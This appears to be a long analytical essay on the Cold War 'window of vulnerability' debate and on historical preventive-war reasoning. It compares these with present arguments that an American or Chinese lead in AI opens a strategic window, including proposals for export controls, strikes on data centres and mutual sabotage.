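Scowcroft conceded the main point to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 18 April, saying that the favourable situation would last only "until they have submarine forces accurate enough to attack silos". Stone suggested that the commission had avoided the subject so as not to raise the possibility of bargaining away the Trident II. The commission did predict elsewhere in its report that submarine missiles would seriously threaten hardened targets in the 1990s, but did not apply this directly to the timing argument. Both men were describing a vulnerability that would grow, which is why the commission wanted a different kind of missile by the 1990s.

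### Why the commission still wanted the MX

The commission recommended putting 100 new missiles in the silos, even though its review suggested that the silos mattered less than people thought. Its main strategic reason was similar to the Committee on the Present Danger's. The Soviet Union had over 600 modern ICBMs that could destroy "hard targets" such as silos and command bunkers. The United States had 550 Minuteman IIIs with fairly good accuracy, but their warheads could seriously threaten only a small share of the equivalent Soviet targets.

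The commission called such a one-sided situation "extremely unstable over the long run". It warned that in a crisis, Soviet leaders might think they could threaten or even begin a conventional or limited nuclear attack because the United States lacked a fully effective response. Scowcroft later compared such a crisis to a game of chicken. He thought that if both sides knew Moscow had the advantage in fast, accurate warheads, the Soviets would be willing to go one step further and the Americans would eventually have to back down.

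Stone thought this contradicted the rest of the report. If the United States could tolerate vulnerable silos because its whole force was secure, the Soviet Union could presumably reason the same way, so threatening Soviet silos would give Washington little leverage. Carnesale objected to the whole scenario on related grounds. A Soviet attack on the ICBMs would leave about 10,000 American warheads able to destroy Soviet cities, industry, air bases and troops, so Moscow would feel safe only if it cared solely about the targets those warheads could not destroy.

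These objections seem strong against the idea of a deliberate Soviet attack. They are less decisive against Scowcroft's crisis scenario, where the outcome depends on what leaders believe about each other. But the commission gave no example of an advantage in hard-target weapons making an opponent back down, so this part of its argument relied on the same kind of judgement about Soviet thinking as the Committee's.

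The commission also thought that cancelling the MX would remove any Soviet incentive to negotiate and make the United States look irresolute, after four presidents had endorsed the missile and the government had spent over $5 billion on it. Woolsey stressed the effect in Europe, where NATO was asking allied governments to accept new American missiles despite huge protests. He said it would have been ridiculous to ask that of Europeans while cancelling the only new American ICBM because nobody could find a place for it at home. Miller replied that people could defend any weapon under development this way. He also noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had reached SALT I and SALT II despite large differences between their forces.

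Putting the MX in silos reduced stability by the commission's own standard, since it gave the Soviet Union ten warheads to destroy in each silo. Carnesale accepted this but thought the effect was small. Even if a first strike destroyed all 1,000 MX warheads, he said, the United States would have another 11,000. The commission also kept the deployment too small to threaten every Soviet silo. Its 1,000 warheads could not cover nearly 1,400 launchers as well as the command posts. Scowcroft explained that the commission "wanted to worry" the Soviets without convincing them that a first strike was coming.

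### Three recommendations and their price

The commission treated its recommendations as inseparable:

- The Air Force would promptly put 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos.
- Engineers would start designing a single-warhead missile of about 15 tons, compared with nearly 100 for the MX, to enter service in the early 1990s.
- Arms control agreements would limit warheads instead of launchers.

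The small missile was meant to undo the effect of multiple warheads. It would carry only one, so an attacker could never destroy more than one warhead by hitting it. Limits on launchers had encouraged governments to put as many warheads as possible on each missile, because the number of missiles was fixed.

A small missile could also be mobile. Woolsey explained that ordinary vehicles turn over at a blast pressure of about 2 psi because the blast gets underneath them. Shortly before the commission met, engineers found that a vehicle that could lower itself to the ground, with a skirt around its edge, might survive nearly 20 psi. An attacker would then have to explode its warheads much closer together to destroy launchers whose exact position it did not know. By Woolsey's estimate, this reduced the land the launchers needed by a factor of 10 or 15, so they could stay on military reservations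 instead of public roads.

The Defense Department supplied these cost estimates, in billions of 1982 dollars:

| Plan | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MX in closely spaced silos | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 22.9 |
| The same, with 300 shelters | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 22.9 |
| The same, with shelters and missile defence | 5.9 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 27.9 |
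| Commission: MX missiles in existing silos | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 14.6 |
| Commission: small missile and basing research | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Commission: both | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 19.9 |

The commission said its package would save $3 billion over five years compared with closely spaced silos. But all of this saving came in the first four years, when Congress had to be persuaded. In 1988 the package would cost $1.9 billion more, because development of the small missile would be speeding up. Most of the cost of building and deploying that missile would come later still. The commission acknowledged significant later costs but did not estimate them.

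### Had the commission closed the window?

Stone told senators that the commission had "closed" the window by returning to the sensible rule that ICBMs need only contribute to a force that is secure overall. Miller similarly wrote that the commission had dismissed the problem as overblown. Many later summaries go further and describe the report as an official finding that the window never existed.

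The commission thought the silos were vulnerable and becoming more so, wanted a more survivable missile within about ten years, and considered the imbalance in hard-target weapons dangerous. The phrase "window of vulnerability" does not appear in its report. When the Federation of American Scientists quoted Scowcroft on the subject, its editors added the words about a closed window in square brackets. Scowcroft said "We didn't deny it. Nor did we accept it" in his American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview, where he called the window a slogan.

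Woolsey summarized the commission's message most accurately when he told WGBH that the vulnerability was "an important problem but you have time to fix it". Members had drafted the passage carefully to tell both camps that they had a point, and each camp later quoted the half it liked. The report removed the urgency from the Committee's argument but left much of its account of Soviet coercion in place. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), which has also praised Team B, republished extracts from the report as still valuable, which would be odd if the report had simply refuted the hawks.

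Van Cleave thought the commission had addressed only the narrowest meaning of the window of vulnerability. He told WGBH that when he and Nitze began using the phrase, it referred most specifically to the ICBMs but also covered bombers, command systems and the general imbalance of forces. The commission was closer to him on this wider meaning than he acknowledged, because it also worried about the imbalance and command systems. They differed mainly over whether Moscow could carry out a coordinated attack well enough to exploit these weaknesses.

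He had a better point about crises. Analysts had traditionally held that every important part of the force should be safe, so that an enemy would not be tempted to strike an exposed part in a crisis. He said the commission reversed this reasoning by assuming that an attack would come only after a crisis had put American forces on alert, which made vulnerable silos more acceptable. The timing argument doesn't need that assumption, since some bombers were always on alert. But the commission did accept a more exposed and more tempting ICBM force for about a decade, even though it had named stability as its main objective.

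Critics on both sides thought the real purpose was to save the MX. Miller called the report a recipe for acquiring it, "nothing more", and Van Cleave said that everyone knew this was the assignment. There is strong evidence that the package was a bargain, and members hardly hid that. Scowcroft said they designed it so that supporters of the MX would accept the small missile, supporters of the small missile would accept the MX, and advocates of arms control would accept both. Woolsey recalled that he and Scowcroft tried the idea on Les Aspin, an influential Democratic congressman, by early February. The commission never wrote up any other solution. Perry signed the report, though he had publicly opposed putting the MX in silos only a few years earlier.

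However, a political motive does not make the timing argument wrong. By Van Cleave's own account, analysts had debated the difficulty of a coordinated attack since the late 1960s, well before anyone needed that argument to justify the MX. The argument also relies on flight times and warhead counts that were little disputed. The bargain explains the recommendation to buy 100 MX missiles much better than it explains the judgement that the whole force was secure. Critics of the missile such as Stone and Miller accepted that judgement.

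### Fifty missiles and a launch option

Reagan endorsed the report on 19 April. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Senators William Cohen, Sam Nunn and Charles Percy wrote to him ten days later to support it and asked him to rewrite the American position in the arms talks to match. They also wanted each country to retire two nuclear warheads for every new one it deployed. The Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983) was less enthusiastic, but saw great value in a small missile if the Air Force based it so that it could survive an attack. In July, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Abiding Realities and Strategic Needs* (1983) judged that the commission had probably achieved a workable consensus.

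The consensus lasted about a year and a half. Scowcroft said that the coalition broke up after the 1984 elections. Congress refused to approve all 100 MX missiles, the administration appeared to back away from the small missile, and each accused the other of bad faith. Some on the left opposed the small missile because they disliked new nuclear weapons, and some on the right opposed it because they wanted the money for missile defence. Reagan had announced the missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, on 23 March 1983, while the commission was still at work. Deutch said its members were "horrified" that he had not consulted them. Scowcroft thought the programme came partly from frustration in the Joint Chiefs of Staff over the long failure to find a safe way to base ICBMs.

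In the end the United States put 50 MX missiles in Minuteman silos, and the small missile never entered service. The Soviet Union deployed mobile missiles, which was closer to what the commission had advised. The United States returned to the single-warhead idea much later and at lower cost. After a review in 2010, the Obama administration decided to reduce the warheads on each Minuteman III from three to one, so that an attacker would on average have to use more than one warhead to destroy each American one. According to von Hippel, the Senate Armed Services Committee was pressing the Pentagon in 2024 for a plan to put extra warheads back more quickly.

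The option of launching before Soviet warheads arrived also outlived the debate. Scowcroft thought it useful for Moscow to know that the United States might do this but "very, very dangerous" to rely on it. Von Hippel argues that the military came to rely on it. General George Lee Butler, who led US Strategic Command from 1992 to 1994, said that war planners were required to destroy 80 percent of the enemy's nuclear forces. He said they found they could not promise this if the president waited out an attack, so they built a procedure that "powerfully biased" him towards launching before any enemy warhead arrived. Crews had three minutes to judge whether a warning was real. In two of the most frightening false alarms, they took eight minutes, and their superiors fired them for the delay.

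The Biden administration's 2022 review stated that the United States keeps the ability to launch under attack but does not depend on it for a credible response. Von Hippel infers from this that the country could give up all its silo-based ICBMs. Perry, who had signed the 1983 report, eventually reached the same conclusion, calling them some of the most dangerous weapons in the world because they could start a nuclear war by accident. The commission's main argument against giving up these missiles was that submarines might one day become easy to find. Woolsey still held this view in his WGBH interview, and worried that the United States might eventually have only eight to twelve missile submarines at sea.

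## Historical cases of states that saw a window closing

The window of vulnerability mattered only if Soviet leaders would use a temporary advantage, and warhead counts and flight times could not show whether they would. Many earlier governments believed that they were briefly ahead or about to fall behind, and what they did provides some evidence.

While the American debate was still going on, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked in *Windows of opportunity* (1984) whether states jump through them. Van Evera describes the article as "somewhat skeptical" about the danger. But in his 1981 book *Between Peace and War*, Lebow had found that fear of impending decline was a major motive for governments that started a number of brinkmanship crises.

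Lebow's later book *The Past and Future of War* challenges the window thesis more strongly. It uses a data set of wars since 1648 and finds that rising, great and dominant powers seldom fought mainly for security or material gain, and far more often fought over standing, meaning their rank among other states. It also finds no support for theories that trace wars to shifts in power. But a government can go to war over its standing and still choose the date based on the military balance, so evidence about motives only partly answers a question about timing.

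Van Evera argues that windows cause wars, even when they exist only in leaders' minds. A declining state's reason to fight soon is matched by the rising state's reason to keep the peace, but he argues that these incentives do not cancel out because the rising state, even if it wants peace, cannot make its promises believable. Game theorists have formalized this problem. The American Interest (2018) makes the related argument that leaders of powers that peak before achieving their ambitions may become rash when they cannot deliver the glory they promised.

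Van Evera counts perhaps ten wars that would not have started without a real or imagined window, from the war between Athens and Sparta to Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. The count rests on his judgment of what would probably have happened otherwise. He studied Japan in 1940–41, Germany from 1933 to 1945 and the United States from 1950 to 1954, partly because the perceived windows there were large or changed sharply. He did not compare how often war broke out with and without windows, because that would have meant measuring windows around the world and through history. His cases can therefore show how leaders behave once they believe in a window, but not how many other governments believed in one and did nothing.

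Leaders' own words are also an imperfect guide to their motives. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that conditions for war would be worse in two or three years. His claim fits the arms spending figures, since Germany had outspent Britain and France combined by about two to one in 1937 and 1938, and they were now catching up. But he was also trying to persuade sceptical officers, some of whom had plotted to prevent a war the year before, and a leader who already wants war has reason to argue that waiting would make it harder to win.

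### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

German leaders saw two windows in 1914. German generals doubted they could win a war once Russia completed its armaments programme, which was due by 1917. The second window was only a few weeks long, because Germany could mobilise about a month faster than Russia and would lose that advantage if it waited while Russia called up its troops.

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said during the July crisis that Germany would never again be so well placed. The civilian leaders were less eager for a general war, but they were more willing to risk one than they would have been if they had expected Germany to grow stronger. They backed an Austrian attack on Serbia, and one German publicist called Russia's response a "touchstone" of whether Russia meant to fight in the future. The reasoning was that if Russia fought now, it would have fought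 later anyway, but the test itself could cause a war that might not otherwise have happened.

Russian generals knew that Germany was considering a preventive war, which was one reason they mobilised early. News of their preparations helped persuade the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, to abandon his late attempt to restrain Austria. Germany's fear of long-term decline had fed a fear of being struck first. Van Evera uses 1914 as evidence for the effects of both fears, which makes it hard to say how much the closing window contributed to the war.

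The Germans were right that the Russian programme was moving the balance against them, but wrong to think they could exploit the time they had left. Van Evera calls the German window "unreal" in retrospect, and a government gains nothing by losing a war now, even if it expects to be weaker in three years.

Japan had better grounds for believing that its window was closing. Its naval planners predicted that their fleet would be 70 percent the size of the American fleet in late 1941, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944, and they thought they needed at least 50 percent. Germany had overrun France and the Netherlands, leaving French and Dutch colonies in Asia almost undefended, and the United States had moved a quarter of its fleet to the Atlantic. In July 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japanese stocks would last two years at most.

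Japan's government then rushed its decision. In early September it set a 10 October deadline for deciding on war. The deadline slipped, but on 23 October the army chief of staff refused to spend four or five days on further study, and a week later two cabinet members asked for one extra day to think. Van Evera finds that the top policy group apparently never seriously examined whether Japan could win a war against a country with about ten times its industrial power. General Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister in October, also doubted that an agreement was worth having, because he expected the Americans to use it to gain strength and attack later.

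Japan's window in 1941 was real by most tests. Japan had a military advantage, could use it to seize territory, and was certain to lose it. But the window was too small for Japan to win the war, because early victories could not make up for American industry and the attack on Pearl Harbor united the American public behind the war. Van Evera thinks that if Japan had waited until the spring of 1942, a German victory would have looked doubtful and Japan might never have attacked.

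Paul Nitze concluded that American weakness had provoked Japan, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. Japanese records partly support this conclusion, since the temporary weakness of American forces in the Pacific made an attack look possible. But Japan also saw an attack as urgent because of the American naval building programme and the oil embargo. A country trying to close its own window of vulnerability can give its opponent a reason to attack before the window closes.

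### NSC-68 and the American window of 1952–54

The United States had its own window after 1945, first as the only country with atomic bombs and then as the country with many more of them than the Soviet Union. According to Gentile, the idea of striking an enemy before it could attack became widespread among American planners, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans were not supposed to strike first.

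The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. The following spring, Nitze led the State Department team that drafted NSC-68, a policy paper that named 1954 as the year of greatest danger. Its drafters expected the Soviet Union to have enough atomic bombs by then to do grave damage to the United States in a surprise attack. Nitze wanted to spend about $50 billion a year on security, but he left the figure out because other officials would not have agreed to a paper that included it. As *NSC-68* recounts, he admitted in 1953 that he had meant the paper to start a political campaign for more defence spending.

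The Korean War made most of that campaign unnecessary. Defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954. By 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was speaking of "our much greater power", and the United States was in a strong position when 1954, the predicted year of maximum danger, arrived. The events of 1954 therefore cannot be used as evidence that the forecast was right, but they do not prove it wrong either, because the warning had helped to produce the rearmament.

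The rearmament that was meant to close a window of vulnerability also opened a window of opportunity. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, shows from the text of NSC-68 that this was part of the plan. NSC-68 called for building so much strength that the United States could push Soviet power back without fighting. Nitze later described this strategy as "taking increased risks of general war" to get a satisfactory settlement.

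American policy became tougher as the military balance improved. In 1950–51 officials planned only a mild response if the Soviet Union cut off or attacked Berlin. In 1952 they planned instead to force the roads open if the city was cut off and to fight a general war if it was attacked. They made similar changes in their plans for Korea and Indochina, while Soviet policy became more cautious. In September 1953 President Eisenhower raised with Dulles the question of whether duty to future generations required the United States to start a war at the best available moment.

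He did not start one. Van Evera, who relies on Trachtenberg's research for this case, accepts that it counts against his theory. American leaders expected to fall from superiority to equality, which was much less frightening than what the Japanese had expected. They also thought a war would bring very heavy losses, their allies would have objected, and Soviet policy had softened after Stalin died.

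Van Evera sees a marked move towards belligerence across the world, while Trachtenberg writes that in practice the government never tried to do more than defend the status quo. Both can be right, because most of the new plans concerned what the United States would do if another country acted first. Nitze disliked this, and in January 1953 he complained that his country was becoming a "hedge-hog", unattractive to attack but not very worrying to anyone.

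### China's nuclear programme

In the early 1960s, the window was the time left before China had nuclear weapons. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the decade. William Foster, head of the arms control agency, said Kennedy would think aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the few Chinese facilities. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed this as talk. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show that the administration went far beyond talk and that Bundy himself led the effort.

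As an assistant secretary of defence, Nitze asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States could "persuade or compel" China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes their April 1963 reply, which listed options from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on weapons plants. The chiefs preferred to act with Moscow and warned that even open force might not work. In May, Bundy tried to discuss China with the Soviet ambassador, who was not interested. That autumn, American officials considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan.

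Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the most to change the argument. Kennedy's advisers had looked for ways to stop the Chinese bomb before anyone had thoroughly examined its likely effects. Johnson concluded in October 1963 that it would not pose a major threat to American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. He later added that an attack might miss some of the facilities, that China could rebuild them, and that the political damage would last a long time. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack. An election was approaching, and the Soviet Union still would not cooperate. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

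China did acquire the weapon, so in that sense the window was real, although American forecasts of the date varied. In early 1961 Air Force analysts thought China might test a bomb later that year, while the CIA thought 1963 most likely. It is less clear whether the United States could have exploited the window. Its analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but the one China exploded used enriched uranium, so an attack planned on their intelligence could have missed an important part of the programme.

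Moscow later considered the same step. After border clashes with China in 1969, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, so a strike would have had to destroy finished weapons as well as factories.

These unused windows are poor evidence of successful deterrence. China had no nuclear weapons to deter the United States before October 1964, and the American records give several other reasons for holding back. Inaction also doesn't show that there was no window. Arguments from Soviet behaviour in the early 1980s have the same problem. Soviet leaders would not have attacked the American silos if the window was imaginary, if it was real but they feared retaliation, or if they had never wanted to attack, as former Soviet officials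 later insisted.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American governments had acted on mistaken forecasts of Soviet strength well before the debate over missile silos. From 1954 to 1957, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had, or would have, hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own bomber fleet to more than 2,500.

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. On 7 November a panel of outside experts gave Eisenhower the Gaither report, which warned of a coming missile gap. Nitze, who was then out of government, helped to write it. If the gap was real, Soviet missiles might destroy most American bombers on the ground, and with them the ability to retaliate. Van Evera notes that the panel also advised Eisenhower to seek a settlement with Moscow while the United States still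 had nuclear superiority.

| Alarm | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NSC-68, 1950 | Greatest danger in 1954 | The United States rearmed and considered itself much stronger by 1953 |
| Bomber gap, 1954–57 | Hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers | About 30 M-4 jet bombers in 1956, and 93 ever built |
| Missile gap, December 1957 | Up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 | Four |

By the summer of 1958, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. The Army and Navy disagreed but had little influence. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the higher figures by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Soviets actually had four ICBMs, which a new estimate in 1961 placed at a single site, while the United States had about forty.

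The analysts had been estimating what Soviet factories could build, and they used those estimates to predict what Soviet leaders would build. But Moscow passed up its best chance to threaten the American bomber force before the United States had many missiles of its own. That counts against the view that Moscow would exploit any opening, though Soviet leaders may have been waiting for a better missile.

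Nitze had a part in the warnings of 1950, 1957 and 1976. The first two gave people in 1976 good reason to ask how much of the new danger came from forces already deployed and how much from projections. His involvement in all three does not show that the last warning was wrong, and the Soviet Union did eventually build a very large missile force.

### People who learned they had been in the wrong race

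Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian-born physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years because he feared what it could lead to. He changed his mind because he believed Germany would build a bomb. German chemists had discovered fission, and even a temporary German monopoly on the bomb could have decided the war. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt, urging the United States to take up the work.

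Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. Its officials thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The American project achieved its first chain reaction that December, six months after the competition had effectively ended. At its peak the project cost about 0.4 percent of American national income a year. In July 1945 Szilárd and about 70 other scientists petitioned that the bomb be used only if Japan had refused to surrender.

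His fear was reasonable in 1939, when he could not know what Germany would decide and underestimating it might have been catastrophic. Governments do sometimes underestimate their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade after the war to build a bomb, but it took four years with the help of espionage.

Daniel Ellsberg had less reason to be certain, because he relied on an official forecast. He arrived at the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1958, when predictions of the number of Soviet missiles were at their highest, and worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack. He and another young analyst did not join the pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. When he learned the real number of missiles in 1961, he concluded that almost every classified study he had read or worked on was invalid. He wrote in his memoir *The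 Doomsday Machine* that he had been working "conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem". He and his colleagues had felt better informed than their critics because they had access to secret estimates, but those estimates had misled them.

The Manhattan Project and the American ICBM buildup both continued after officials learned that the rival was not ahead. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, heard in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German bomb project to deter, and he left. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason, and officials pressed him not to tell the others why. After 1961 the United States knew that it had about ten times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union, but it went on building them.

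## Claims that an AI lead or lag opens a window

Ellsberg relied on secret estimates from his own government, whereas the main claims that AI has opened a strategic window are public. An AI company, a Washington think tank and a few individuals have made these claims. They variously want governments to lock in the American lead, prepare to stop China if it is about to overtake, or threaten sabotage against any country that tries to dominate.

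### A lead of months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case that an AI lead would open a window in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, which could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. He compared a country without superintelligence to Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

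Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological gap in the Gulf War. If each year of AI research yields ten years of ordinary progress, a lead of two or three years would roughly equal that gap, but a six-month lead would equal only about five years. His further claim that a lead of months could decide the contest therefore depends on a much faster jump from roughly human-level systems to far superhuman ones.

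He also thought such a lead could defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones would disable the weapons. The submarines on which the Scowcroft Commission had relied would then be vulnerable. A later article in Lawfare says he could be right, but that nuclear arsenals might prove hard for AI to disable.

He also wanted a long lead for safety, because the United States could spend six months of a two-year lead making sure that it could control its AI systems. If the lead were only two months, it would almost certainly race ahead for fear of China.

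Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes similar ideas spreading among Biden administration officials after the release of ChatGPT. They came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. They sought to slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips.

### Locking in the American lead

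The fullest current argument for using a lead before it disappears is *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China in the most capable models if they act now. It warns that this opportunity may not last, and thinks people will probably look back on 2026 as the year when American AI could have pulled far ahead.

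Anthropic expects transformative AI, which it pictures as a "country of geniuses in a data center", to arrive by 2028. It cites Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, as a sign of how fast models are improving. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

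An AI lead in finding software flaws is a good example of a narrow window. One side can briefly find flaws that the other cannot, and the advantage shrinks as owners repair the flaws or rivals build similar models. The example does not show that a lead would matter as much in other military fields.

The second premise is that computing power is the bottleneck. Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with world-class researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but thinks they have too few advanced chips. It says they have kept up by smuggling chips, by using chips in foreign data centres that American export law does not cover, and by distillation. A laboratory carries out what Anthropic calls a distillation attack by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts on a rival's model, collecting the answers and training its own model to imitate them.

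Anthropic also assumes that gains compound. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and as models take over more of the research, a better model will help build an even better one. A two-year lead would then keep growing, whereas without compounding it would mean only that China got in 2030 what the United States had in 2028.

Recent experience does not clearly support this. American laboratories have far more chips than Chinese ones, yet Anthropic puts their lead at "at least several months". It blames smuggling and distillation for the lead not being larger. Chinese laboratories may also have learned to get more out of each chip, though Anthropic thinks such innovations have not made up for the shortage. If Anthropic is right, the American lead should widen once Washington closes the loopholes, but closing them will achieve less if Chinese efficiency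 explains more of the result. Anthropic gives no calculation for its figure of 12 to 24 months.

It is also unclear why the window should close soon. Anthropic believes that the gap in chips is already widening, so it does not expect Chinese factories to end the American advantage. It worries instead that Washington might loosen its controls, or leave the loopholes open until transformative AI arrives. The dates of Nitze's window depended on when each side could field its new missiles. A window that depends on policy is harder to check afterwards, because if the United States tightens its controls and stays ahead, people can credit the warning or conclude that it was unnecessary. Historians have the same difficulty with NSC-68.

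Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic describes a continuing contest that it does not expect either side to win outright. The contest is over four things: the most capable models, their adoption at home, their sale abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. In Anthropic's bad scenario, American models are still a few months ahead in 2028, but China adopts its own models faster and sells cheaper systems to the rest of the world. Anthropic still considers model capability the most important of the four. It wants a long lead so that democracies can set the rules for AI and companies feel less pressure to skip safety checks.

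Anthropic wants tighter export controls, penalties for distillation, and government support for selling American AI abroad, none of which involves force. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses similar language about data centres, where it says democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead".

### Stopping a rival on the verge

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) includes the opposite case, in which China might get there first. Its author is Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes does not predict when AGI will arrive. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists, and considers the choices governments would face in four phases:

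- Both countries are pursuing AGI.
- One country is on the cusp of it.
- One country has it and the other does not.
- Both countries have it.

He recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants it to track progress towards AGI more closely, prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, and keep a diplomatic channel open with Beijing.

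The summary on CNAS's website does not specify what intervening would involve, but Stokes's full report lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures, according to a South China Morning Post story summarised by the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). The military measures include strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before China has achieved AGI. Stokes has in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, since American models are currently months ahead.

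Most of the press coverage derives from that one story, but Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, also quotes passages about sabotage from the report. In one, Stokes suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He is much more worried about bombing, and the French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling it the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

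Stokes wants agencies to work out in advance what intelligence would justify a military strike to stop China achieving AGI first. Headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) are accurate, but they make the proposal sound more immediate than it is. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that attacking data centres because of how China might use them later would be extremely reckless. Such a strike would be preventive rather than preemptive, since Beijing would not be about to attack.

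Two of Stokes's own points make such a strike hard to justify. He warns that AGI might not arrive as a single event or be visible from outside, in which case Washington could not tell when China was close to it. He also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. If so, Washington would have less reason to risk a war over its invention and more reason to watch what China did next.

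In the early 1960s American officials at least knew they were waiting for a Chinese nuclear test, but an attack based on their intelligence could still have missed part of the Chinese programme. Bombing an AI programme could fail for a simpler reason, because a trained model is a set of files that its owners can copy to another site.

These difficulties are a reason to hold the exercise, because during it officials would have to decide, before a crisis, what evidence would convince them. Stokes also examines AGI's effects before the ways of stopping it, a better order than Kennedy's advisers followed with the Chinese bomb.

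### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence. They reasoned that each power could sabotage its rivals' AI projects with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres, and that fear of sabotage would deter all of them from seeking a monopoly. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and thought the world was already approaching it.

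They believed the arrangement could be stable, but that governments would need to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection for rivals to know what was happening inside them.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence fails on timing. A country with a second-strike capability can absorb an attack before deciding how to respond, but a country that threatens sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be too weak. It must therefore judge from incomplete intelligence whether a project is a bid for dominance and how close it is to working. This is closer to launching missiles on warning than to waiting out an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such threats would keep the peace.

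The proposal also conflicts with Anthropic's, which is for democracies to have a commanding lead. In Anthropic's good scenario, that lead is still growing in 2028. Anthropic does not ask for a monopoly, but Beijing might see little difference between a monopoly and a commanding lead. If China accepted the reasoning of Hendrycks and his colleagues, American success in locking in a lead would give it a reason for sabotage.

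### How the claims compare with Nitze's

| Claim | Gap | How someone could exploit it | Why time is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitze | Soviet missiles can destroy American silos | Moscow makes threats in a crisis | New American missiles will close the gap in the late 1980s |
| Anthropic | China has too few advanced chips | Democracies set the rules and gain military advantages | Loopholes may let China catch up before transformative AI arrives |
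| CNAS | China might be first to build AGI | Beijing turns AGI into wealth, weapons or influence | Washington's choices change once China has AGI |
| Hendrycks and his colleagues | Data centres are open to attack in every country | Rivals sabotage a bid for dominance | Sabotage has to come before the bid succeeds |

Nitze had figures for the silos but relied mostly on judgement for the claim that a president would give way. Anthropic similarly offers a good deal of evidence about chips but much less about how a lead of a year or two would let democracies set the rules. Stokes addresses this question more fully than the others and is more cautious as a result.

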